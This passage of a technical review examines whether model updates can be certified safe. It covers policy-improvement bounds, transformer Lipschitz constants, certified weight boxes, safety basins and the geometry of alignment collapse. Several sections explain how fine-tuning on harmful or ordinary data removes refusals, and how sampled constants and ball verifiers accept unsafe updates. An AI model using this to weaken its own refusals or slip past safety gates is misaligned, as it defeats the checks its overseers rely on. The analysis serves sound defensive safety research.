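Other recent methods make updates more stable without restoring the theorem's guarantee. Qi and colleagues replace PPO's ratio test with an estimate of the divergence. Their simplest version compares |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| for the sampled token with a threshold. This fixes the two examples above by letting the rare token's probability grow and stopping the large shift in the common token's probability. In training on mathematics problems, it was more stable and reached higher scores than GRPO. However, this quantity is only a lower bound on the total variation distance, because probability can move among the other tokens while the sampled token's probability stays the same.

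*Fibration Policy Optimization* keeps separate limits for whole responses and single tokens, and lets the developer tune the radius. A positive radius allows training at γ = 1, but the radius no longer comes from the improvement bound, so the method is a heuristic. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the classical bound for a wide family of divergences. The penalty in their bound still has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, and their algorithm clips on estimates for individual tokens. The best version scored 50% higher on mathematics and 14% higher on coding than standard clipping. These scores are evidence of better training, but they don't guarantee that any particular update improves reward.

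A different premise fails in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The reward for a token is the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, which has no lower limit as the teacher's probability approaches zero. M is then infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing at any discount. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the teacher with a blend of teacher and student. If the teacher's share is c, the reward for a token can't fall below log(1 − c), or −0.69 for an equal blend. This fixes the missing lower limit, but the reward still has no fixed upper limit when the student's probability is tiny, and the penalty for long responses remains.

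Developers often prune or compress a model before deployment, so even a valid certificate for the trained policy might not cover the model that users receive. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of the feed-forward channels from a language-model agent, and its performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, nearly collapsed. They prove an improvement bound for randomly perturbed policies, which guarantees improvement with 95% probability only when the certified average gain is at least 4.4 times the standard deviation that the perturbations cause. The certified gain is calculated after subtracting the classical penalty, and the proof requires a discount below 1. Their training method estimates the required quantities from samples, so it uses the theorem as a guide to how much noise to add.

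## Lipschitz constants of transformers and certified regions of weights

The policy-improvement bounds depend on the distance between two policies, but they don't limit how far a given change in the weights can move a policy. A Lipschitz constant for the output as a function of the weights provides that limit. For a large transformer, the constants that researchers can prove are usually too large to be useful. Researchers can also estimate the constant by sampling, but the estimate may be too low to give a valid bound.

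### Multiplying the layers

Most research on Lipschitz constants concerns changes to a network's input, not its weights. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) points out that the two are linked. Updating one layer's weights changes its output, which is the next layer's input. A network's sensitivity to its early weights therefore depends on the Lipschitz constants of all later layers with respect to their inputs.

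A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Common activations such as ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two inputs. For a plain stack of K layers, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the resulting bound:

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

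The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is always an upper bound on the network's constant, but it is tight only when each layer's most-stretched direction lines up with the next layer's. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the product is 10²⁰.

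The bound grows further in transformers because they add each block's output to its input. Even a block with a constant of 1 can double a change, for example if it copies its input. With 24 blocks like this, a 12-layer transformer has a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for fully connected networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

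### Sampled constants and proved ones

A developer can also measure the slope at many inputs and take the largest value. This gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the network may be steeper elsewhere. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2024) compares this lower bound with the product bound. For a small classifier with two input numbers, the largest slope at the training points was 135.8 and the product bound was 389.1. A dense search over a million points found a slope of 144.2.

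For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training. To check whether the lower bound had missed much steeper inputs, the researchers took the 1,000 training images where a smaller network, ResNet18, had the steepest slopes and blended them. The slopes rose by less than a factor of two. The researchers conclude that the lower bound is much closer than the product is to the network's real sensitivity on realistic inputs.

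This is good evidence about typical behaviour, but a certificate needs an upper bound. Even in the two-input example, a proof based on 135.8 would have been wrong at the point where the slope was 144.2.

In language models, the Lipschitz constant can also depend on a few rare inputs. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how steeply the loss of LLaMA-2-7B changes with the vector that represents each input token. The slope was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens but much larger for a few, which set the maximum. A sample without those few tokens would have given a much lower estimate of the constant.

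The Lipschitz constant also changes during training. In one of Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks, the lower bound on the constant grew 63-fold between initialization and the end of training, so a value measured at the start would not have been valid for the finished network.

### Dot-product attention has no global constant

An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. It computes the weights by taking dot products between tokens and applying softmax, which turns these products into positive numbers that add up to 1. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, so the difficulty in bounding the layer's Lipschitz constant comes from the multiplications before and after softmax.

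Kim and colleagues prove that standard dot-product attention has no finite constant over all inputs. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Token i then gives token j a weight proportional to e^(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a product of learned weights. If xᵢ is zero, all N tokens get equal weight, and the output is their average. Raising xᵢ slightly shifts weight towards the larger tokens if a is positive, and the output changes at the rate

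a × (variance of the tokens) + 1/N

With a = 1 and three tokens at 0, s and −s, this rate is 2s²/3 + 1/3. It is 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, so no single number bounds it for every s.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed distance of zero. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because real inputs come from a finite set and are therefore bounded. This is true for the first layer, but the magnitude of the inputs to later layers depends on the weights before them, so a proof about weight updates must also bound how much an update can enlarge those inputs. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds for attention also grow with the magnitude of the inputs and the length of the sequence, so a constant proved for short prompts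 may not hold for long ones.

Most transformers apply layer normalization before attention. It rescales each vector to a standard size, which keeps the inputs to attention bounded, but it can greatly magnify differences between vectors that are nearly constant across their coordinates. Scrivens bounds the Lipschitz constant of layer normalization by the layer's largest scale weight divided by √ε, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With a scale weight of 1 and the common choice ε = 0.00001, the bound is 316. If the rest of every block had a constant of 1, the product of the bounds for a 12-layer transformer would be about 10⁶⁰.

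Kim and colleagues propose a different form of attention that has a global Lipschitz constant. It scores tokens by the distance between them instead of their dot product, and it uses the same weights for queries and keys, the two vectors that attention compares. The bound on its constant still grows with sequence length N, as log N or √N·log N depending on the norm used to define the constant.

### Transformers trained to a fixed constant

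A developer can set a limit on the Lipschitz constant before training instead of measuring the constant afterward. Newhouse and colleagues did this for transformers by changing the architecture and capping the weights.

They removed layer normalization and divided attention scores by d instead of the usual √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. They also replaced x + block(x) with the average

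((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x)

where N is the number of layers. The average has a constant of at most 1 if the block does, so depth no longer increases the bound. After every training step, they limited the spectral norm of each weight matrix. They trained with Muon because its updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so the cap can offset whatever a step adds.

This worked well at a small scale. A transformer with a constant below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. At 145 million parameters, trained on web text, the cost was much higher:

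| Model | Training tokens | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norms capped at 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% |
| Spectral norms capped at 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Spectral norms capped at 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Standard model | 0.7 billion | None | 39.4% |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 lost nearly half the standard model's accuracy. The one that matched the standard model needed four times as many tokens, and its bound has no practical use because it guarantees an output change below 1 only for input changes smaller than 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

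The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is probably very loose. Over 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard one. Newhouse and colleagues infer that the model operates far from the worst case, but small activations on one batch don't prove that its Lipschitz constant is small.

The caps did have other benefits. The capped models trained stably without layer normalization, while the same architecture diverged without caps. Of two small image classifiers with equal accuracy of about 45%, the one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 withstood deliberately misleading changes to its input better than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

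### Jumps that no constant covers

Capping the weights doesn't help where the output jumps. In deployed language models, jumps come from expert routing, greedy decoding and rounding.

Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo noted that selecting the highest-scoring experts makes a mixture-of-experts model discontinuous in its gate weights. Suppose a gate picks one of two experts, with scores of 2.001 and 2.000 and outputs of 5 and −5. A weight change that raises the lower score by just over 0.001 changes the output by 10, nearly 10,000 times the change in score. This ratio grows without limit as the scores get closer. Greedy decoding is discontinuous for the same reason, since it selects the highest-scoring token.

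A version of the margin argument still works away from ties. Let g be the gap between the lowest score among the selected experts and the highest score among the rest. If each score changes by at most K per unit of weight change, the selection stays the same until the weights have moved at least g/(2K). A guarantee for a whole text must cover every token at every expert layer, so the smallest gap sets the radius. A 4,000-token text passing through 40 expert layers produces 160,000 gaps. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest would typically be about 0.000006.

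Rounding matters because many developers store weights in a low-precision format to save memory. The usual scheme, described by Xu and colleagues, divides the range of a group of weights into 2ᴺ − 1 equal steps, where N is the number of bits, and rounds each weight to the nearest step. With 4 bits and a range of 0.1, each step is 0.0067. A small update then either leaves a stored weight unchanged or moves it by a full step.

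Rounding also moves the model away from the weights that a proof covers. In this example, the typical error is about 0.0019 per weight, or a distance of 1.9 across a million weights. A certificate for the original model covers the rounded one only if its radius is at least that large. Xu and colleagues also found that rounding LLaMA-2-7B to 3 bits made its loss noticeably steeper in the input, even though the numerical error was small. A Lipschitz constant measured before rounding may therefore be too low afterwards.

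### The ball verifier

Scrivens's method, the Lipschitz-ball verifier, uses the margin argument to decide whether to accept an update. With a margin m and a valid Lipschitz constant L, every model in the ball of radius m/L around the checked model is safe by the chosen measure. The developer only has to compute the length of the update, which takes far less work than repeating the safety tests, and doesn't need a learned classifier to make the decision.

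The earlier GPT-2 experiment trained only adapter weights, a small added set, while the original weights stayed fixed. Its estimated L of 0.168 implied a radius of about 97, which Scrivens capped at 2.53. The estimate is too low if any of the eight unsafe points found outside the cap was closer than 97. Scrivens reports only that all eight lay beyond 1.5 times the capped radius, or about 3.8. The largest probe used to estimate L was half the length of the whole adapter vector, and 97 is 19 times that length, so the unsafe points were probably much closer. An unsafe point at a distance of 10 would imply an average slope of at least 1.63, nearly ten times the estimate.

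The results inside the capped ball don't confirm the constant either. An L of 0.168 allows perplexity to rise by 0.43 at the edge of the ball, but the largest rise among the 50 random points tested was 0.05, which reduced the margin from 16.31 for the checked model to 16.26. Scrivens takes this as evidence that the bound is tight, but a rise so far below the limit doesn't test the bound.

The figure of 1/384 for a typical random probe comes from the angle between the probe and the gradient. The slope along a probe is the gradient's length times the cosine of that angle. The squared components of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The typical cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 1/384 for 147,456 weights.

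Taking the maximum of 100 probes helps a little. The largest of 100 random cosines is usually about 2.75/384, or 1/140. Scrivens multiplied the largest measured slope by five, which would still leave the estimate about 28 times too low. This calculation holds for small probes. Larger ones also pick up curvature, so the actual error could be smaller or larger. One backward pass would give the exact length of the gradient at the checked model, although the slope could still be higher elsewhere in the ball. Fine-tuning may move the weights in the steep direction that random probes miss, because its gradient may align with the safety score's gradient far better than a random vector does.

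### Larger tests of the ball verifier

A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), compares sampled and proved Lipschitz constants for small recurrent networks that steer a simulated robot past obstacles.

| Number of weights | Sampled L | Proved L | Radius from sampled L | Radius from proved L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
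| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 768 | 9.32 | 560 | 0.0511 | 0.00085 |
| 5,760 | 7.19 | 2,223 | 0.0529 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

The sampled Lipschitz constant hardly changes with size, while the proved upper bound grows more than a hundredfold. At 17,408 weights they differ by a factor of about 770. The true constant could be anywhere up to the proved bound. Scrivens's random tests inside the balls found no unsafe controller at any size, so they can't determine the true constant.

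Another experiment shows that a sampled constant can fail. A simulated robot arm was trained among obstacles, and a new constant and ball were estimated after each re-check of its controller. In one of five runs, the verifier accepted 6 unsafe updates in 400 checks. A ball built from a valid constant can't contain a model that is unsafe in the scenarios it covers.

The largest test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training 1.26 million adapter weights for 200 steps. The ball had a radius of 0.011, and steps that stayed inside it needed no further check. When a step left the ball, the model had to pass a test on a set of adversarial prompts before a new ball could start from the new weights.

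| | 10 test prompts | 50 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted by the ball | 158 of 200 | 151 of 200 |
| Prompt tests run | 42 | 49 |
| Prompt tests failed | 0 | 20 |
| Final model safe | Yes | No |

Scrivens argues that the mechanism works with any safety test, because a similar share of steps fell inside the ball and were accepted in both runs. But that share depends on the length of the steps and the radius of the ball, and it doesn't show whether the accepted models were safe.

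The final result of the 50-prompt run is harder to reconcile with the guarantee. The run ended with an unsafe model, which could not have happened if training had returned to the last safe model after every failed test and every ball had contained only safe models.

The margin may be part of the explanation. The radius of 0.011 came from dividing a margin of 1.0 by a constant of 90.59, but the final model in the 50-prompt run counted as unsafe with a score of 0.98. If a drop of 0.02 is enough to fail, the margin should be at most 0.02 and the radius at most 0.00022. A score that counts passed prompts also changes in discrete steps, so strictly it has no Lipschitz constant.

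In the 10-prompt run, the model ended 2.583 from its starting point, or 234 times the radius. Scrivens presents this as evidence that a chain of balls can cover long distances. But the run used 43 balls, and movement inside each ball can add at most one radius to the final distance. If the radius stayed the same, more than 80% of the distance came from steps that left a ball, and those steps were checked only on the ten prompts.

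Scrivens also derives a formula for the constant of a transformer with adapters, which would avoid sampling. For GPT-2 it gives a radius of 0.00018 per layer, enough for about 3.5 training steps, and for a 7-billion-parameter model it gives 0.00011. These radii are too large because the derivation multiplies the effect of each layer's update by the constants of all later layers, but the check used to calculate the radii omits that product. If each of the 11 layers after the first had a constant of 2, the safe radius for the first layer would be 2,048 times smaller.

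### Certified boxes of weights

A developer can also compute a safe region directly, without first finding a single constant for the whole network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set of weights that contains the current ones, and every model in it must satisfy

expected value of φ ≤ δ

where φ is a score for which lower is better, such as the error rate on an earlier task, and δ is the limit. The current weights alone form a valid but useless domain, so the aim is to find a large one. Any update then becomes safe, whatever data or training method produced it, if the developer moves the result to a nearby point inside the domain.

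Finding the largest possible domain is intractable, so the main version of the method uses a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Clipping each weight to its limits is enough to move an update into the box. To prove that the whole box is safe, the method uses interval bound propagation, which calculates each unit's lowest and highest possible values. For example, if a unit multiplies an input of 2 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, its value is between 1.8 and 2.2. If the next weight is between 0.4 and 0.5, the output is between 0.72 and 1.1.

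Finally, the method compares the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class's score is still higher, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of tested examples that pass is therefore a proven minimum accuracy on those examples for every model in the box. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

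The search for a large box works as follows:

1. Adjust the limits to make the box larger, with a penalty if the proved accuracy is too low.
2. Raise the penalty while the accuracy requirement fails, and lower it when there is room to spare.
3. Save the box at regular intervals and stop before the search converges.
4. Recompute the guarantee for each saved box with the real accuracy, since the search itself uses a differentiable substitute.

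The last step keeps the guarantee valid even if the search finds a poor box. Saving early boxes matters because the largest one isn't always the most useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that gave the best accuracy on the next task came early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the search later widens the limits on weights that have little effect on the output, while the weights that the next task needs stay almost fixed.

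To extend the guarantee from a sample to the population it came from, the developer subtracts an allowance for sampling error. The developer calculates this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, which gives 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence. The bound applies only if the examples were not used to choose the box.

### Why the early layers barely move

Interval bounds become looser with depth because they cover the worst case, in which all errors push in the same direction. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each input may be off by up to r. The bound on the sum's error is 100 × 0.1 × r, or 10r. If the errors were independent, the typical error would be only about r. After three such layers, the bound is 1,000r.

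The effect of varying weights in the first layer passes through all the later layers, so early layers need far narrower weight ranges than the last layer to meet the same accuracy requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network the early layers may be effectively frozen. Their method also assumes activation functions that never decrease as their input rises. GELU, which is common in transformers, has a small dip and would need a modified bound.

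Their experiments used shallow networks. On Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, they trained a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. The certified method was competitive with standard techniques for preventing forgetting, and unlike most of them, it also gave a proven minimum accuracy. Average accuracy fell for all the methods as tasks accumulated in the two harder versions of the benchmark, where the network isn't told which task an image belongs to.

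The certificate could severely limit learning on a later task. In a two-task version of the hardest setting, accuracy on the second task averaged 20% with an ordinary box. Fixing 82.5% of the weights, selected using a small sample from the second task, raised the average to 73%, although results varied widely between runs. Without that sample, the best average was 39%. The guarantee on the first task holds for any later data, but the developer had to know roughly what the model would learn next to get a useful box.

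For Split-CIFAR, the equivalent test with photographs, they trained a full ResNet18 on the first task and then updated only the classifier on top of it. In the version where every task is to decide whether a picture shows an animal, their method was more accurate than the alternatives. Its proved minimum accuracy was below the measured accuracy of the alternatives, as expected for a worst-case figure.

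In the text experiments, the researchers used frozen language models to turn each text into a list of numbers, then trained a single linear layer to classify it. They certified that layer's accuracy on toxic comments and updated it on five other hate-speech datasets. They ran a similar test on sentiment in several languages. The proved minimum accuracy was often substantial, and accuracy on the new data was sometimes as good as without the certificate and sometimes slightly lower.

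A single linear layer is the easiest case for interval bounds. With a fixed input, each weight appears only once in the calculation, so the range for every class score is exact. By contrast, the adapters in Scrivens's two language-model experiments are in attention layers throughout the network, so a change to one passes through every later layer before it reaches the output.

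## How safety behaviour changes as weights change

Certified regions rest on proofs, but researchers can also measure how safety changes with the weights. They alter a language model's weights, test how often it still refuses harmful requests, and plot the results. Models tend to keep refusing after large random changes, but much smaller changes in particular directions can make them stop.

### The safety basin

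Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, drew the first such map, for four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna. They picked a random direction d in weight space, scaled it in each layer to the length of that layer's own weights, and measured

f(α) = S(w + αd)

S is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. At α = 0.1, every layer has moved by a tenth of its own length. The test used 80 harmful prompts, and a program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase.

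In all four models, S stayed low and flat near the original weights, then jumped, almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. But the models' scores on mathematics, history and policy questions peaked at the original weights and declined gradually away from them.

Greedy decoding makes safety scores jump, which accounts for part of the step shape. The map is also coarse enough that a steep but continuous rise between two neighbouring points would look the same as a jump. It had 20 steps per axis over a range of α from −0.5 to 0.5, so neighbouring points differ by 5% of the weights' length.

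*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that the shape is unique to safety. But the basins appeared mainly under right-or-wrong scoring of whole answers. Scoring by the probabilities of the answers gave a smooth curve. Chen and colleagues don't think thresholds fully explain the basins, because inside a basin the model often worded its answer differently and still got it right. Basins widened with model size, and a model with half a billion parameters had a smooth curve even under right-or-wrong scoring.

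A basin's depth depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues averaged the safety margin, 100 minus the attack success rate, over random changes of up to half the weights' length. For one version of Mistral, the average was 74.1 with the default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 20.8 without it.

### Steep directions

Fine-tuning doesn't move weights in random directions. When Peng and colleagues trained LLaMA2 on harmful examples, each pass through the data moved the weights further from their starting point, until they left the safety basin. Mixing in an equal number of safe examples kept them inside it.

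Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of direction at equal distances. For random directions, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Along the most damaging direction they could find by optimization, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance plotted. Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Training on data similar to the model's original data was about as harmless as random noise, while with a general instruction dataset, performance held over a shorter distance. Harmful data destroyed refusals quickly but left mathematics, coding and knowledge intact. Measuring safety along random directions can therefore miss the few directions that matter most, as can estimating Lipschitz constants from random probes.

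A theorem that Chen and colleagues borrow from research on input attacks shows a wide gap between random and worst-case changes. Suppose a developer adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and averages the safety score over the noise. However rough the original score is, this average has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(√(2π)σ) in the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. A sharper form of the theorem then guarantees that it stays above 0.5 for any update shorter than 1.28σ, or about 0.004. Across the model's 7.6 billion weights, the noise has a length of about 260. The model therefore tolerates random changes nearly 70,000 times longer than the updates the theorem covers. The guarantee also applies only to the average over noisy copies, whereas a developer normally deploys one model.

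In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same unevenness as a "narrow safety basin". They subtract a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and call the result the alignment direction. LLaMA2 stayed safe when its weights moved over a wide range along this direction, but it quickly stopped refusing when they moved in the directions that training on harmful data took. Those directions were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006.

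Only a small minority of the directions perpendicular to the alignment direction must be ones along which safety falls steeply. In billions of dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, yet refusals survive random changes. Yang and colleagues' inference that perpendicular movement endangers safety is therefore too broad. Penalizing all perpendicular movement can still help, because it also limits movement in the harmful directions. In a test where a tenth of the training data was harmful, such a penalty cut the share of unsafe replies from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy on the task.

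### The alignment instability condition

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that curvature can bend an ordinary fine-tuning run towards the steep directions, even if the run starts in a harmless one.

They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses on a set of safety prompts, and they assume that the starting model already matches the ideal distribution exactly. The safety loss Q, meaning the drop in this measure, then equals the KL divergence between the old and new models on those prompts. For a small weight change Δw,

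Q ≈ ½ΔwᵀFΔw

where F is the Fisher information matrix for the safety prompts. There is no term proportional to Δw because the starting model is optimal.

Suppose that F in this formula has ten eigenvalues of 1,000, that the rest are zero, and that the model has a billion weights. A step of length 0.01 along one of the ten sensitive directions gives a loss of 0.05. A random step of the same length gives an expected loss 100 million times smaller. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task would therefore almost never do harm if it moved the weights at random.

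Springer and colleagues study a real training path instead of a random step, and they make three assumptions about that path, which they call the alignment instability condition.

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few eigenvectors of F account for nearly all its curvature. Let M be the space they span and P the projection onto it.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in M at the start.
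- **Curvature coupling.** Let H be the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The vector Hg, which describes how the path bends, does have a component in M. Its size after weighting by F is ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖, and this is at least some positive number γ.

The rest is a short calculation. Treat gradient descent as a continuous path, with time t equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The initial velocity is −g. As the weights move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the acceleration is +Hg. The path therefore begins as

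w(t) − w(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms

Inside M the first term disappears, because g has no component there. What remains has a Fisher-weighted length of at least ½γt², and putting this into the formula for Q gives

Q ≥ ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8, approximately

The drift into M grows with the square of time, and the safety loss grows with the square of the drift.

### A smooth path to a sudden failure

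A model with two weights shows the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x + 0.001xs and the safety loss be 50s². At x = s = 0, the slope along s is zero, so training starts by changing only x. But the slope along s is 0.001x, and it grows as x grows. After time t, x is about t and s is about −0.0005t². With a learning rate of 0.01:

| Steps | Sensitive weight s | Safety loss Q | Largest possible change in unsafe rate |
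|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.0005 | 0.0000125 | 0.25 points |
| 200 | −0.002 | 0.0002 | 1 point |
| 500 | −0.0125 | 0.0078 | 6.25 points |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 0.125 | 25 points |

Ten times as many steps produce 10,000 times the safety loss. The last column treats Q as a KL divergence and applies the cap √(Q/2) from Pinsker's inequality. This cap grows only a hundredfold because it depends on the square root of Q.

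Nothing in this model changes abruptly, but half of the safety loss at step 1,000 arises after step 840. A developer who tested at steps 100 and 200 would see almost no change and might expect the rest of the run to be safe. The fine-tuning loss is very smooth, with a smoothness constant of L = 0.001, and the descent lemma holds at every step. A guarantee about the training loss can therefore hold throughout the run while safety deteriorates.

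The published proof has gaps, however. The quadratic formula for Q has an error that may grow with the cube of the distance moved, and early in training that distance is proportional to t. For small t, an error of order t³ can exceed the predicted t⁴ growth. If both terms had a coefficient of 1, the predicted growth at t = 0.1 would be 0.0001 and the allowed error 0.001. The cubic error vanishes if the outputs on safety prompts have exactly zero first-order response to the initial gradient, but the proof doesn't use this condition. For large t, the expansion of the path stops being accurate. The fourth-power law therefore applies, at best, to training of intermediate length.

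Inside that window, other effects compete with the drift from curvature. If g has even a small component in M, that component produces drift proportional to t, which is larger at first. The sensitive directions also rotate as the weights move, and the law holds only if the curvature coupling is stronger than the effect of that rotation. The calculation covers only plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, not Adam.

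### Tests on two small models

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety structurally inevitable, but only when their condition holds. Of their assumptions, they directly tested only low-rank sensitivity. They estimated F for Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B from 100 safe responses, and its eigenvalues fell off sharply in every part of both networks. If each response contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, regardless of the true F's rank. The steep decline among those 100 is therefore better evidence for the assumption than the estimate's low rank.

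They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets. One set of runs changed all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. An AI judge rated replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen3, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
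| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random general instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| General instructions flagged as risky by earlier research | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful replies | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

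These ratings were predicted with an overlap score, ΔwᵀFΔw, computed from a compressed version of each run's weight change. In runs that changed all the weights, the score separated the bad advice and openly harmful data from the summaries, random instructions and mathematics.

The overlap measure failed on the flagged general instructions, which raised LLaMA's harm rating to 3.70 even though their overlap was similar to that of the benign datasets. Developers most need a warning in this case, because nothing in the text looks harmful. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the compression, or the variety of the instructions, may have hidden the overlap. Mathematics is also an awkward case, because it belongs to the low-overlap group but did nearly as much damage on Qwen3 as the financial advice.

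With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relation to harm. One proposed reason is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which makes the original model's Fisher matrix a poor guide. Another is that curvature coupling matters more under LoRA, but calculating the coupling for these models required too much compute. The score is also calculated from the finished weight change, so a developer can't use it until training is over. The ratings come from the end of each run, so they can't be used to test whether safety loss grows with the fourth power of time.

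### Routing from recognition to refusal

A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that ordinary fine-tuning mostly leaves this recognition intact but disrupts what they call routing, the stage in the late layers that turns recognition into refusal.

In one set of experiments, training LLaMA-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instructions raised its unsafe reply rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, fell less but still noticeably, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Selecting examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety usually reduced the damage, but the unsafe rate still exceeded 50%. This fits the idea that safety can fail without an initial gradient conflict, but it doesn't show that curvature was the cause.

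Guo and colleagues also tracked the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix, a measure of curvature, in each layer. Extra safety training made it about 100 times smaller in most layers. After training on 100 ordinary examples, it rose 11.2-fold in a key matrix of the last layer, while a similar measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. A developer measuring the safety-trained model's curvature would have found a very flat region shortly before refusals collapsed.

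The rise in curvature may only be a symptom of the model becoming less sure about refusing, although it has been interpreted as part of the mechanism. The curvature estimate uses the gradient of the log-probability of refusing. If a single score determines the refusal probability p through the usual logistic curve, the squared gradient with respect to that score is (1 − p)², which is 0.0001 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. This alone would raise the measured curvature 2,500-fold if p fell from 0.99 to 0.5, whatever caused the fall.

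The internal activations provide more direct evidence. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal beats compliance. Nearly full restoration would be expected at this point, because only the final normalization and the conversion to token scores remain. Copies at earlier layers restored less, which is better evidence of where the damage occurred.

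The best support for the routing account is that refusals are easy to restore. After training on 100 ordinary examples, training on ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to zero. Starting each reply with a fixed apology, without changing the weights, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. A fixed phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so much of that information must still have been in the weights.

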